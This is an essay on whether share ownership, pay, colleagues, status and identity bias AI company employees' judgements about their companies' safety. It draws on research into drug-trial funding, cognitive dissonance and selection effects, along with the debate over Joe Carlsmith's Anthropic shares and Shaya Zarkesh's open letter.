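Careless methods don't seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better at blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. The reviewers list other ways sponsors can influence a study, including how researchers frame the question, analyse the data and choose what to report (Medical Xpress, *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products*, 2017). *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research*, a 2016 review, adds that researchers with conflicts of interest more often choose a comparison treatment that will make the product look good, or finish a trial without publishing it.

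A scientist can report every number accurately and believe every word of her paper even if someone else chose a weak treatment to compare the drug with. Companies also have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work, which would produce more favourable results even without bias.

The review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results about 17% less often than the conclusions of other studies did. Choosing a promising drug or a weak competitor changes the results, but it doesn't explain why the conclusions fail to match them. Either the authors interpreted their data too favorably or they wrote conclusions more favorable than they believed, and we can't tell which from the published papers alone.

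### Engineers and geoscientists on climate change

Oil companies rely on engineers and geoscientists, who have the training to follow much of the evidence on climate change and may lose work if governments restrict fossil fuels. In *Science or Science Fiction?*, Lefsrud and Meyer (2012) analysed survey answers from 1,077 members of these professions. The respondents differed considerably in what they claimed about climate change and in how they justified their authority to speak about it. Lefsrud and Meyer studied how professionals present themselves as experts on "the truth" and how this relates to their attitudes to regulation, but did not measure the effect of a salary.

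The disagreement is still informative, because people with similar training, in professions the oil industry depends on, did not all reach the conclusion that suits the industry.

When a petroleum geologist does doubt that people are changing the climate, her pay is an obvious possible explanation, but there are others. She may find recent warming less remarkable because she studies how the climate changed over millions of years, and she would think the same if a museum employed her. She may have been more willing to join an oil company because she already opposed environmental regulation. Or she may accept the science privately but answer surveys differently because she expects them to influence policy. Comparing her with geologists outside the industry would help test whether her field explains her doubt, and asking her again after she changed jobs would help test whether her earlier views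 on regulation do.

How she spends her own money could help with the third. If she says that the sea will hardly rise and then buys a low-lying house on the coast to leave to her children, she probably means it, but she may not if she quietly refuses to buy there.

### How far do these cases resemble AI companies?

Like the securitisation managers, employees of AI companies understand a complicated product better than most outsiders, earn more when it sells, and work among people in the same position. The managers had expert knowledge and their own homes at risk, yet on average they did no better than people who knew less. That is a reason not to assume that people in this position would notice if something were badly wrong.

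But the managers apparently did not expect a crash, and the authors with ties mostly played down varenicline's risks. Many employees of AI companies, by contrast, say openly that their product may be catastrophic. Carlsmith thought so when he joined Anthropic, so it would be odd to say that his salary keeps him from understanding the danger.

If pay biases employees like him, it probably does so later in the argument, when they conclude that their company should build the technology anyway because others would build it less carefully. The equivalent in 2005 would have been a banker who predicted the crash, admitted that her bonds were making it worse, and argued that a responsible bank should sell them before a reckless one did. Cheng and colleagues' study provides little evidence about how people in that position reason. Other AI company employees think the danger is small, and the comparison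 with drug companies is closer for them.

AI company employees' openness about the danger counts in their favour, but only to a limited extent. A drug company loses sales when its consultants call a drug dangerous, but a similar admission can do less harm to an AI company, because a technology that could destroy the world also sounds powerful enough to be worth buying and seems to need careful people to build it.

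The own-money test is also much harder to apply to AI company employees. A banker's house fell in value if she was wrong about housing, but nothing an AI employee can buy will lose value merely because her company turns out to do more harm than good. If she has stopped saving for retirement, she may sincerely expect a catastrophe, or at least a very strange future, but we can't infer from this whether she thinks her company makes the catastrophe more likely. She would sensibly make almost the same plans for old age whether she believed the company slightly raised the risk or slightly lowered it. Her shares in the company are no better as a test. They will pay if it makes money, so she could keep them whether she believes it does the world good, does harm, or makes no difference.

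## What do AI company employees stand to gain or lose?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after a public offering at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) put the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each.

Few employees are likely to own close to that average. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), the average is based on 1.77 billion shares that employees have options to buy and 1.03 billion restricted stock units (promises of shares at a later date), all priced at $83 each. The total ignores tax and the roughly $5 billion that employees would have to pay to use their options. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) cites an estimate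 that 598 employees, not counting the founders, have at least $100 million each. Someone who joined last summer probably has far less than the average.

Salaries are small by comparison. In late 2025, a reader of Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic estimated that the company was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. It would take 80 years to earn $44 million at that rate.

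The shares have also been volatile. They closed at $97.17 on the first day. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports a low of $73.85 the following week and a close of $106.45 on 30 November. Between that low and that high, roughly a week apart, an employee with the average number of shares and options gained about $17 million on paper. By Friday 4 December the shares had fallen to $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). That price implies a value of about $1.66 trillion for the company.

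### What would an employee lose by leaving?

Companies usually hand over shares gradually. Promised shares become an employee's own when they vest, and someone who resigns normally forfeits any that have not vested. EconoTimes reports that on the day trading began, employees had not yet worked long enough to receive any of the restricted stock units in its calculation. At $83 a share, these were worth $85 billion, or about $16 million per employee. Some of the options may not have vested either.

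The $44 million overstates what the average employee gains by staying, because she could keep any vested shares if she left. But $16 million is still 29 years' pay at $550,000 a year.

Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Fore reports that those who aren't founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company announces its 2026 earnings. Until spring, their wealth depends on the company's success. After that, an employee who worries about her own judgement can sell her vested shares and put the money elsewhere.

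Great wealth may also make a job easier to leave. An early employee who has sold $10 million of shares will never need another salary, even if she has $50 million more to lose. A colleague who joined six months ago may have a new mortgage and almost no vested shares. It isn't obvious which of them would find it harder to resign. The experiments also gave little reason to assume that bias grows in proportion to the sum at stake.

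### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's most recent valuation, as of June 2026, was $852 billion. It also reported talk of weak demand for the company's shares on the secondary market, where holders of unlisted shares sell them privately. An employee whose shares have no daily price and few buyers has more reason to hope for a successful public offering, and so to avoid anything that might delay it.

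Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Meta develops its models in-house. Employees who hold shares in Alphabet, SpaceX or Meta also own part of a search engine, a rocket business or a group of social networks. A setback in AI would therefore cost them a smaller proportion of their wealth than it would cost someone at Anthropic or OpenAI, though they could still lose a well-paid job.

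The companies' fortunes are also linked. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic and Amazon nearly 15% (Dina 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). At the flotation price, Google's stake was worth about $210 billion. A DeepMind researcher with Alphabet shares therefore gains a little when Anthropic does well, even though it is a rival. Praising Anthropic isn't entirely against her interest, and criticizing it isn't purely self-serving.

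### Which belief does the money reward?

If an engineer at one of these companies decides that the company does more harm than good, tells nobody, and keeps working, her salary stays the same, her shares keep vesting, and the share price doesn't move. The company pays her to stay whether or not she believes it is net positive, so the money mainly pressures her to believe that working there is permissible.

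Owning shares also gives employees a financial reason to oppose decisions that would reduce the company's revenue. If delaying a new model for two months of safety tests lowered the share price by 1%, an employee with the average holding would lose about $440,000 on paper. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders, whose stakes Fore puts at about $19.9 billion, would lose about $200 million. Such conflicts are realistic. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth.

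Most employees have no say in whether to delay a model. The opinion of someone who maintains the payroll system, for example, doesn't affect the value of her shares. The conflict of interest is stronger for the person who tests the model and writes the report that could cause the delay, and strongest for whoever reads the report and decides. To judge how compromised an employee is, it helps to know what she can influence as well as how many shares she has.

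Shares give employees some reason to be careful, because the share price will fall if a rushed model causes an expensive scandal. But if the model kills everyone, shareholders lose no more than anyone else. Owning shares makes going faster more attractive, but gives employees no extra reason to fear that outcome.

Anthropic has tried to keep some of its decisions away from people with money at stake. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board.

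But the company has also created a special class of shares that lets employees vote on a limited set of matters. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If they considered doing so, employees' opinions would matter collectively in a way that one engineer's doesn't, and the voters would have billions of dollars at stake in what the company did next.

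### What if the money is going to charity?

Anthropic's co-founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Pollard values the combined pledges at $112 billion at the flotation price. Each co-founder would keep about $4 billion, so the pledge reduces their personal stake but still leaves it very large.

Anthropic encourages other employees to give by matching their donations with company shares. According to an employee's comment on Carlsmith's essay, relatively early employees get a 3:1 match on up to half of their shares, and later ones get a 1:1 match on up to a quarter. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that figures Anthropic showed prospective investors gave some indication of what its charitable giving will cost shareholders.

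Suppose an early employee with 100 shares gives away 50. The company adds 150, so charities receive 200 and she keeps 50. If she cares as much about the charities' money as about her own, her stake grows from 100 shares to 250. If a later employee gives away 25 of her 100 shares and the company adds 25, her stake grows to 125. Until the charities sell, a generous employee can therefore have more reason to want the share price to rise than she had before giving shares away.

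Other donors are in a similar position. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake in the company into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, Pollard reports. A higher share price could still bring more money to the causes they care about. A 10% fall would take about $11 billion from the co-founders' pledges, more than the little over $8 billion that Coefficient Giving, the funder Moskovitz and Tuna set up, has directed to all its causes since 2014.

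Replying to a critic of his shareholding, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways shares might lead an employee astray. They might bias her judgement of the facts, for example when she evaluates whether a model is safe. Or she might judge the facts correctly but choose what is best for her as a shareholder over what is better for the world. Pledging the shares to charity helps with the second problem, because she no longer wants the money for herself. It helps much less with the first, because she would still like the model to turn out to be safe, and she may be less suspicious of that wish when the money is for malaria nets than when it is for a bigger house.

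She can also reasonably count the donations as a benefit of the company's success, which makes the problem harder. If charities could spend the co-founders' pledged $112 billion and still save a life for every $5,000, which is optimistic, they would save about 22 million people. On this crude count, those lives would justify the company's existence unless it raised the chance of everyone alive dying by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. The acceptable increase would be much smaller if future generations were counted too. Nobody can estimate the company's effect on that risk to within a quarter of a point, so a donor who wanted the company to continue could conclude that its existence was justified by adjusting a guess no one can check.

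The optimistic figure is also open to doubt. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A reader arguing with Anthropic's employees in late 2025 pointed out that a philanthropist's money is useless if the world ends before anyone spends it.

### The argument over Carlsmith's shares

Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and one reader of his essay asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares. The reader argued that if part of his job was to evaluate Claude, a basic precaution would be to make sure he didn't stand to lose a huge sum by concluding that further training or release was unsafe. The reader thought that people who assess risk at AI companies should ideally sell their other AI investments too, but that holding shares in their own company was much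 worse, because employees have more influence over its value.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. An employee who favoured safety in a major decision, such as whether to drop out of the race to build advanced AI, might lose a lot of money. He noted that the conflict also affects employees outside safety work, and above all leaders, who have the most shares and influence. He acknowledged that refusing shares would remove much of the problem, although an employee on a cash salary might still keep quiet to protect her job.

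He nevertheless planned to take the shares. He might give much of the money away, and he thought that many people who share his charitable aims should be glad, on the whole, that some Anthropic employees had accepted shares, depending on how much they donated and to what. He also acknowledged selfish reasons, namely security, the freedom to change careers and fund his own projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. He would keep thinking about the decision, talk to colleagues and friends, and give the shares up later if his role or the wider situation changed.

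He deserves credit for naming his selfish reasons, since citing charity alone would have sounded better. The plan's weakness is its timing. In November 2025 he had no vested shares, and giving them up would have meant declining an offer. Later, he will have to give up something he owns, after months or years among colleagues who have kept theirs. If people are more prone to wishful thinking when they might lose something than when they might gain something, as the pattern experiments suggested, he will be worse placed to decide then than he was in November 2025. He could have reduced this risk by writing down in advance what would make him sell, such as being given a say in whether to release a model.

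In the same discussion, the Anthropic employee who had never noticed his shares affecting his decisions said he thought the good he could do with the money was worth the risk. But he had fairly seriously considered committing all of his shares irrevocably to charity, or never taking possession of them. The main attraction was that outsiders could then see that the company had an employee without this particular bias. He did not expect it to improve his judgement much. When challenged about influences he might not notice, he conceded that he was biased in many ways, including by his friends and his high-status job, but he thought the value of his shares contributed very little.

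Moore and colleagues' advisers favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee, which is better evidence for this than his own impression. Shares may add little to the bias of someone who already works for a company and likes the people there. That would be a reason to worry less about his shares and more about his job. But those advisers had only a few dollars at stake, so their behaviour is almost no guide to the effect of several million.

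Other readers disagreed about whether shares make an employee's warnings more or less credible. One suggested that a warning should count for more if acting on it would cost the speaker money. Another answered that this doesn't persuade the public, because people struggle to tell what is in a company's interest, and many already believe that companies talk about extinction to attract business. The argument might work better inside the company. An employee with shares who asks her colleagues to accept a costly delay can point out that she will lose money too, which a colleague without shares can't do.

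### Would it help to pay safety staff in cash?

The objection to Carlsmith's shares suggests a simple reform, paying safety staff the same total amount in cash. Auditors already work under a similar rule. Carlsmith distinguishes this from paying all AI company employees in cash, and from expecting safety staff to give up their shares without compensation, which would be a very large pay cut. He points out that much lower pay would make safety jobs less attractive to researchers who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money. Some of them would presumably work on making models more capable instead.

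Anthropic would find it hard to pay all its employees in cash. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the flotation, against commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power. Its employees' options and stock units were worth $232 billion at the flotation price. Paying only safety staff in cash looks affordable. If they made up a tenth of the workforce and had average holdings, replacing their unvested stock units would cost about $8.5 billion over several years.

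Keeping cash pay equal in value to shares would be more difficult. Anthropic's options let employees buy shares at an average price of $2.91, which is probably close to what the shares were worth when the company granted the options. By the flotation the price had risen about 28-fold. A safety researcher who had accepted the same value in cash would have been treated fairly at the time, but her colleagues would now be many times richer than she is. Researchers who expect the company to succeed will therefore want shares, and the people most willing to take cash will be those who doubt that it will. Such doubt might not be a bad quality in someone who checks for danger, but paying in cash would make good candidates harder to find.

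The company would also have to pay the cash promptly. If it promised a researcher $4 million for staying four years, she would have as much reason to stay as if it had promised her shares. Her pay would no longer depend on whether a model went on sale, but she would feel the same pressure to believe that working there is permissible.

Even with these limits, paying cash instead of shares seems worth trying for the small group of people who test models for danger and report what they find. They have unusually strong influence over costly decisions, and outsiders have to rely on their word. Outsiders can check whether an evaluator owns shares, but not whether those shares affect her judgment.

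Paying an evaluator in cash instead of shares would not remove the financial stake of the people who read her report. A decision that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1% would cost the seven co-founders about $1.4 billion in total at the flotation price, or about $280 million if they kept their pledges to charity and ignored what the charities would lose. The argument for cash applies more strongly to the founders than to any evaluator, but it is too late to act on it because they already own their shares.

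## How do colleagues, status and identity affect what employees believe?

The Anthropic employee who thought his shares hardly affected his judgement listed other things that did, including the people around him, a secure and prestigious job, a reluctance to hurt anyone's feelings, and knowing things that outsiders don't. Another participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay recalled an argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe something probably distorts judgement more than owning shares does.

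This may well be true. Moore and colleagues' advisers favoured their clients even on a flat fee, and nobody paid the debaters to believe in the side they had drawn. But neither experiment compared the influence of colleagues with that of a large shareholding. The two are hard to separate at an AI company, because unvested shares help to keep the same people working together for years.

The claim is also convenient for anyone who owns shares. An employee can't easily give up her colleagues, so if they are the real problem, she may as well keep her shares. The participant who recalled the argument concluded instead that an employee should decline the shares and also have an explicit plan for resisting her colleagues' influence, and thought that people who are pessimistic about AI need such a plan too.

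### How colleagues can change a person's mind

An employee hears the case for her company more often than the case against it because of the people she spends time with. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, and over a year her colleagues mention eight of those in favour and three of those against. She could weigh all eleven fairly and still end up with too favourable a view of the company.

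Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith worried that he would absorb his colleagues' opinions, as people tend to do. He had already published his main views on AI, so he can compare his later opinions with them. He also planned to stay in touch with people who see things differently. He did not promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he saw too little reason to distrust his future conclusions.

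Fear of losing friends mainly affects what people say. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Many participants went along with the actors when they answered aloud, but far fewer did when they wrote their answers down. Silence at work can still change beliefs. If thirty people on a team all keep their doubts to themselves, each of them sees twenty-nine colleagues who seem to have no doubts.

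Being an insider gives an employee a motive to believe that her company is important, which is different from believing that it does good. If she knows about next year's model before any government does, she will probably enjoy thinking that the model matters. In a 1944 lecture, *The Inner Ring*, C. S. Lewis warned students that the wish to belong to a select circle can lead people who are not yet bad to do very bad things. He expected the invitation to do wrong to come casually, over a drink or a cup of coffee, from someone they liked. An employee loses her place in the circle when she resigns, so status, like salary, is mostly a reason to stay.

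She may also need to think of herself as a good person, and that need would affect her even if she never told anyone what she thought of the company.

### Cognitive dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, such as "I am a good person" and "my work puts people in danger". The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in the 1950s that people try to reduce this discomfort, often by changing whichever thought is easiest to change. An employee might therefore decide that the work is safe, since that is much easier than finding another job.

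The most famous test of the theory is *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959). (This Carlsmith was a psychologist, not the one who joined Anthropic.) Students at Stanford University spent an hour on very dull tasks, repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of spools and then giving 48 pegs a quarter turn each, over and over. The experimenter paid some of them either $1 or $20 (roughly $11 or $220 today) to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable.

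Afterwards, an interviewer asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. Students who had not praised the tasks rated them −0.45 on average. Those paid $20 to praise them gave an average of −0.05, and those paid $1 gave +1.35.

Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, so the well-paid students could go on thinking the tasks were dull. Those paid $1 had a poor reason to lie, so they felt more discomfort and reduced it by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad. The psychologist Daryl Bem later suggested that this could happen without any discomfort. The students might have inferred from their own behaviour, as an onlooker would, that they must have rather liked the tasks if they praised them for only a dollar.

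On either explanation, modest pay can change a belief more than high pay does, which counts against the usual suspicion of large salaries. A well-paid engineer can tell herself that she does the job for the money and keep a low opinion of the company. If the company halved her pay and she stayed, she would need another reason, and the obvious one is that the work does good.

But that excuse only works for someone comfortable with working for money. An employee who thinks of herself as an altruist can't ease her conscience about working for a company that may endanger everyone by saying that it pays her $550,000 a year. If the theory is right, the people who care most about doing good should feel the most pressure to believe in the company.

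### Does the theory survive replication?

The dollar experiment had only about 20 students in each group. Festinger and Carlsmith also left out 11 of their 71 participants, including a few who refused the money or told the next student the truth.

Later researchers mostly used a simpler method called induced compliance. Participants write an essay against their own opinion, and the experimenter either stresses that they are free to refuse or tells them to write it. People who are given no choice have an excuse for what they write, so the theory predicts that people who choose to write the essay will change their minds more.

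Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, using a design based on an earlier experiment by Croyle and Cooper. Participants who could refuse ended up with much the same attitudes as those who had no choice, with no statistically significant difference. The result held when the researchers changed which participants they excluded and how they measured attitudes.

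Vaidis and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on whether the method provides robust evidence for dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentaries, Sleegers, Vaidis and colleagues (2024) add that the wider literature is weakened by studies that were too small and a lack of open data and methods.

The replication did find that people who wrote against their own opinion ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay, whether or not they had a choice. Writing the essay may have made them think of arguments for the other side, as preparing for a debate may have done for Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters. If so, people can persuade themselves even when their conduct doesn't conflict with their conscience.

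Vaidis and colleagues did not vary how much they paid people, so they did not test the comparison between $1 and $20. But that comparison depends on the idea they did test, that people change their minds when they lack an excuse for what they did, and their much larger experiment found no sign of it. The claim that modest pay changes beliefs more than high pay is now best treated as a possibility, and it is too weak a basis for setting salaries.

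### Identifying with an employer

People who identify with an organisation feel its successes and failures as their own. In 1992, Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth measured this by asking 297 former students of a religious college questions such as whether criticism of the college felt like a personal insult, and whether they said "we" rather than "they" when talking about it. Those who identified more with the college gave it more support, including money.

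Identifying with an employer can also make people more likely to act unethically on its behalf. In a 2010 study, Elizabeth Umphress and colleagues surveyed employees about actions such as exaggerating the truth to make their company look good. Employees who identified strongly with the company were more willing to take such actions if they also believed strongly in returning favours. This is evidence about conduct rather than belief, since some of them may have known they were exaggerating.

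The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people often reason in ways that protect their standing among people like themselves, which he calls identity-protective cognition. This can be sensible for the individual. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but she can lose friends if her group disagrees with it. Similarly, a payroll engineer's opinion of the AI company she works for won't change what it does, but it could make time with her colleagues very uncomfortable.

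In a 2017 paper, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of invented results. Some participants were told the table showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. Reading the table correctly required comparing proportions instead of picking the largest number. People who were good with numbers did well on the skin cream version. On the gun ban version, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, so political disagreement about the results was greatest among the most numerate participants.

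This result became popular because it seems to show that clever people are better at fooling themselves. But in 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. It would be a mistake to assume that being clever either makes AI researchers especially prone to bias or protects them from it.

### When the mission is itself a stake

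Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a team that ran its internal research infrastructure. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. About three months later, he published an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), which describes a non-financial stake.

Zarkesh starts from a belief that many of his colleagues sincerely hold, that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. If they are right, there are altruistic as well as commercial reasons to keep it ahead, and both count against any safety measure that might lose it the lead. He became disturbed by how much justification seemed to be needed for decisions that risked putting the company behind.

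The same belief gives employees a motive to think badly of rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a rival leads and 15% if Anthropic leads, but that racing for the lead adds three percentage points because everyone has less time for safety. Racing and winning would then lower the risk from 20% to 18%, so racing is the responsible choice. But if the rival becomes more careful and the risk with it in the lead falls to 17%, racing and winning would raise the risk to 18%, although nothing about Anthropic has changed.

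An employee who has worked hard to keep Anthropic ahead has something to lose when OpenAI acts responsibly, because her work may then seem less justified. She can avoid that conclusion by deciding that OpenAI's new safety measure is a publicity stunt. Zarkesh found it "deeply unsettling" to consider that work he had been proud of might have made the world worse. He thinks the company has a similar incentive to stay pessimistic about its competitors' intentions.

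Zarkesh's main example is OpenAI's decision on 22 November to publish figures showing how well its base models predict text, which AI companies normally guard closely. OpenAI proposed using such figures to help set shared limits on AI progress. He calls this "a true olive branch". 新浪科技's *研究者离职后公开信爆火* (2026), a Chinese account of the letter, says he was disappointed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the disclosure only one approving sentence in a long essay on slowing AI progress.

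That example is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular. 新浪科技 also reports that Zarkesh complained that an essay by OpenAI's leaders, published the same day as Amodei's, ignored Anthropic's proposals. The companies might have neglected each other's ideas out of ordinary rivalry. Zarkesh also acknowledges that OpenAI may have chosen a measure that suits it, and that the figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do.

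Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to think it desirable to make progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Each change may have had a good reason, since the rest of the industry was changing too, but they all made it easier for Anthropic to compete.

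Anthropic's latest changes go in the opposite direction. It has let outside evaluators work inside the company, delayed training its next model and moved many researchers from capabilities to safety. Zarkesh gives it a great deal of credit for these decisions.

He also says he didn't appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), he had called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there. Noticing the conformity did not make him question the company's distrust of its competitors.

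After leaving, he could still be influenced by the people around him. He spent much of the next three months in hundreds of conversations with employees of other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists. He came to think he had judged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, too harshly. He may have been correcting a bias or absorbing the opinions of the people he now talked to, and it is hard to tell which from his letter.

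### Wanting to be the good guys

Vendrov (2026), who worked at Anthropic about three years ago, thinks the company seeks power on the condition that its people can go on seeing themselves as good. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, he says they want to look good to themselves, to each other, to thinkers they admire and even to future historians, and that the company makes serious sacrifices for this. He doesn't accuse them of putting on a show.

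He thinks many individuals there are wholeheartedly trying to do good, but that a large organisation can't coordinate thousands of people around anything so complicated, only around a short message such as "we are the good guys". He similarly criticises OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity as vague.

It is difficult to say what evidence would count against Vendrov's theory, because it can explain Anthropic's selfish acts as seeking power and its sacrifices as protecting its self-image. An exception would be a good deed that required a sacrifice and made employees think less of themselves, but such deeds must be rare anywhere. The essay also relies partly on imagination, including a scene in a tent at a desert festival where the founders decide to start the company, which Vendrov says plainly he is imagining.

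Vendrov suggests that people at Anthropic mainly need to look no worse than Altman, and this part of the theory is easier to check. If they judge themselves against a rival, their standards should rise and fall with the rival's behavior. An employee who defends a decision by saying that OpenAI would have done something worse is making this comparison, and a listener can ask her what she would think of the decision if OpenAI didn't exist.

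### The "race to the top"

Anthropic declined to comment on Zarkesh's letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). The company's chief executive had just published the fullest defence of its strategy, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In it, Amodei says that a "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using competition to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

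When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This answers part of Zarkesh's criticism. A rival that copies a safety practice only to attract staff has still adopted the practice, so the strategy can work even if Anthropic's employees doubt that rivals are sincere. An employee who believes in the race to the top should expect rivals to become safer, and be pleased when they do. But sincerity matters a great deal for an agreement to slow down, because each company has to trust the others in cases the rules don't settle.

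Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in the strategy, which works better for a company that is ahead, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, despite many mistakes, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

He gave examples in an October reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz (2026) lists them in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, including Anthropic's support for a California AI safety law, its strict safeguards against biological weapons and its delay in releasing its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to act as it did in several cases. Some support also comes from a critic, CA23 (2026), who calls the strategy deeply flawed in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* but thinks Anthropic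 has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Employees who believe in the strategy therefore have real evidence for it and are not necessarily rationalising, although this evidence does not show that the improvements outweigh the acceleration.

The weakest step is from "the strategy works better in the lead" to "we must lead". One of Calvin's complaints was about the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which Amodei agreed could have been handled better. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei writes that the race to the top still works to some extent, but less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. An employee who finds coming second unthinkable goes further than her chief executive's argument.

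### How could anyone measure these pressures?

Social influences are harder to measure than financial ones because a company records how many shares each employee owns, but not how much she would mind losing her friends. Researchers could still estimate some of these social influences if a company let them survey its staff.

A list experiment could estimate how many employees are hiding doubts. Half the employees see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "this company does more harm than good". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 20% of employees agree with the extra statement, although none of them has had to admit it. If only 5% say so in a survey with their names on it, the other 15% are probably keeping quiet. But even if all 5,300 of Anthropic's employees took part,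 the estimate could easily be wrong by five percentage points.

Zarkesh's claim about rivals needs a different test. Researchers could describe a new safety measure to employees, tell half that their own company had proposed it and half that a competitor had, and ask both groups whether the proposal was sincere. With about 390 people in each group, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points.

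Employees might reasonably trust their own company more because they know the people who work there. Running the same test at two companies would help, because if Anthropic's employees think Anthropic is the more sincere of the two and OpenAI's employees think OpenAI is, at least one group is wrong.

The results could also help separate the influence of colleagues from that of shares. Because Anthropic's value rose so quickly, two people who joined the same team a few months apart may have the same friends but shares worth very different amounts. If the richer of the two is typically no more suspicious of competitors, the employee who blamed his friends rather than his shares was probably right.

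## Did the job produce the belief, or the belief lead to the job?

If nearly everyone at an AI company thinks it is net positive, the job may have persuaded them, or they may have taken the job because they already thought so. A selection effect is agreement that comes from who joins and who leaves, without anyone changing their mind. Belief change occurs when the job or the stake changes someone's view. The same inducement can cause both, since a large offer of shares might attract people who already approve of a company and also win over some who don't.

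### How staff can agree without anyone changing their mind

Suppose 1,000 engineers are qualified to work at a company, and half of them think it is net positive. Of those 500, 200 (40%) join. Of the 500 who doubt it, 25 (5%) join anyway, perhaps for the money or because they hope to do some good from inside. The company now has 225 engineers, 89% of whom think it is net positive.

Suppose that working there converts 10 of the 25 doubters. Even this high rate of conversion raises approval only from 89% to 93%. A poll of 100 of the 225 employees would have a margin of error of four or five points, about as large as the change. Approval would also reach 93% if those ten doubters resigned instead. The table compares these cases with a company that hires people whatever they think of it and then converts most of its doubters.

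| What happened | Staff who approve | All staff | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers were likelier to join | 200 | 225 | 89% |
| The same, then 10 doubters changed their minds | 210 | 225 | 93% |
| The same, then 10 doubters resigned | 200 | 215 | 93% |
| Opinion did not affect who joined, then 88 of 113 doubters changed their minds | 200 | 225 | 89% |

A single staff poll can't show whether the job produced the belief or the belief led to the job. A company that has changed nobody's mind can get the same result as one that has converted almost four fifths of its doubters.

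### Why the two explanations call for different discounts

A selection effect is a reason to give less weight to how many employees agree, but not to think that any of them judged badly. If the job changed an employee's belief, that is a reason to give less weight to her own judgement, unless good evidence changed her mind.

In the example, approvers were eight times as likely to join as doubters, so the staff was 89% favourable even though qualified engineers were evenly split. The staff would also have been 89% favourable if 80% of qualified engineers had approved and approvers had been only twice as likely to join. An outsider who knows only the 89% can't tell whether informed people in general are evenly split or mostly in favour, even if every one of them is unbiased.

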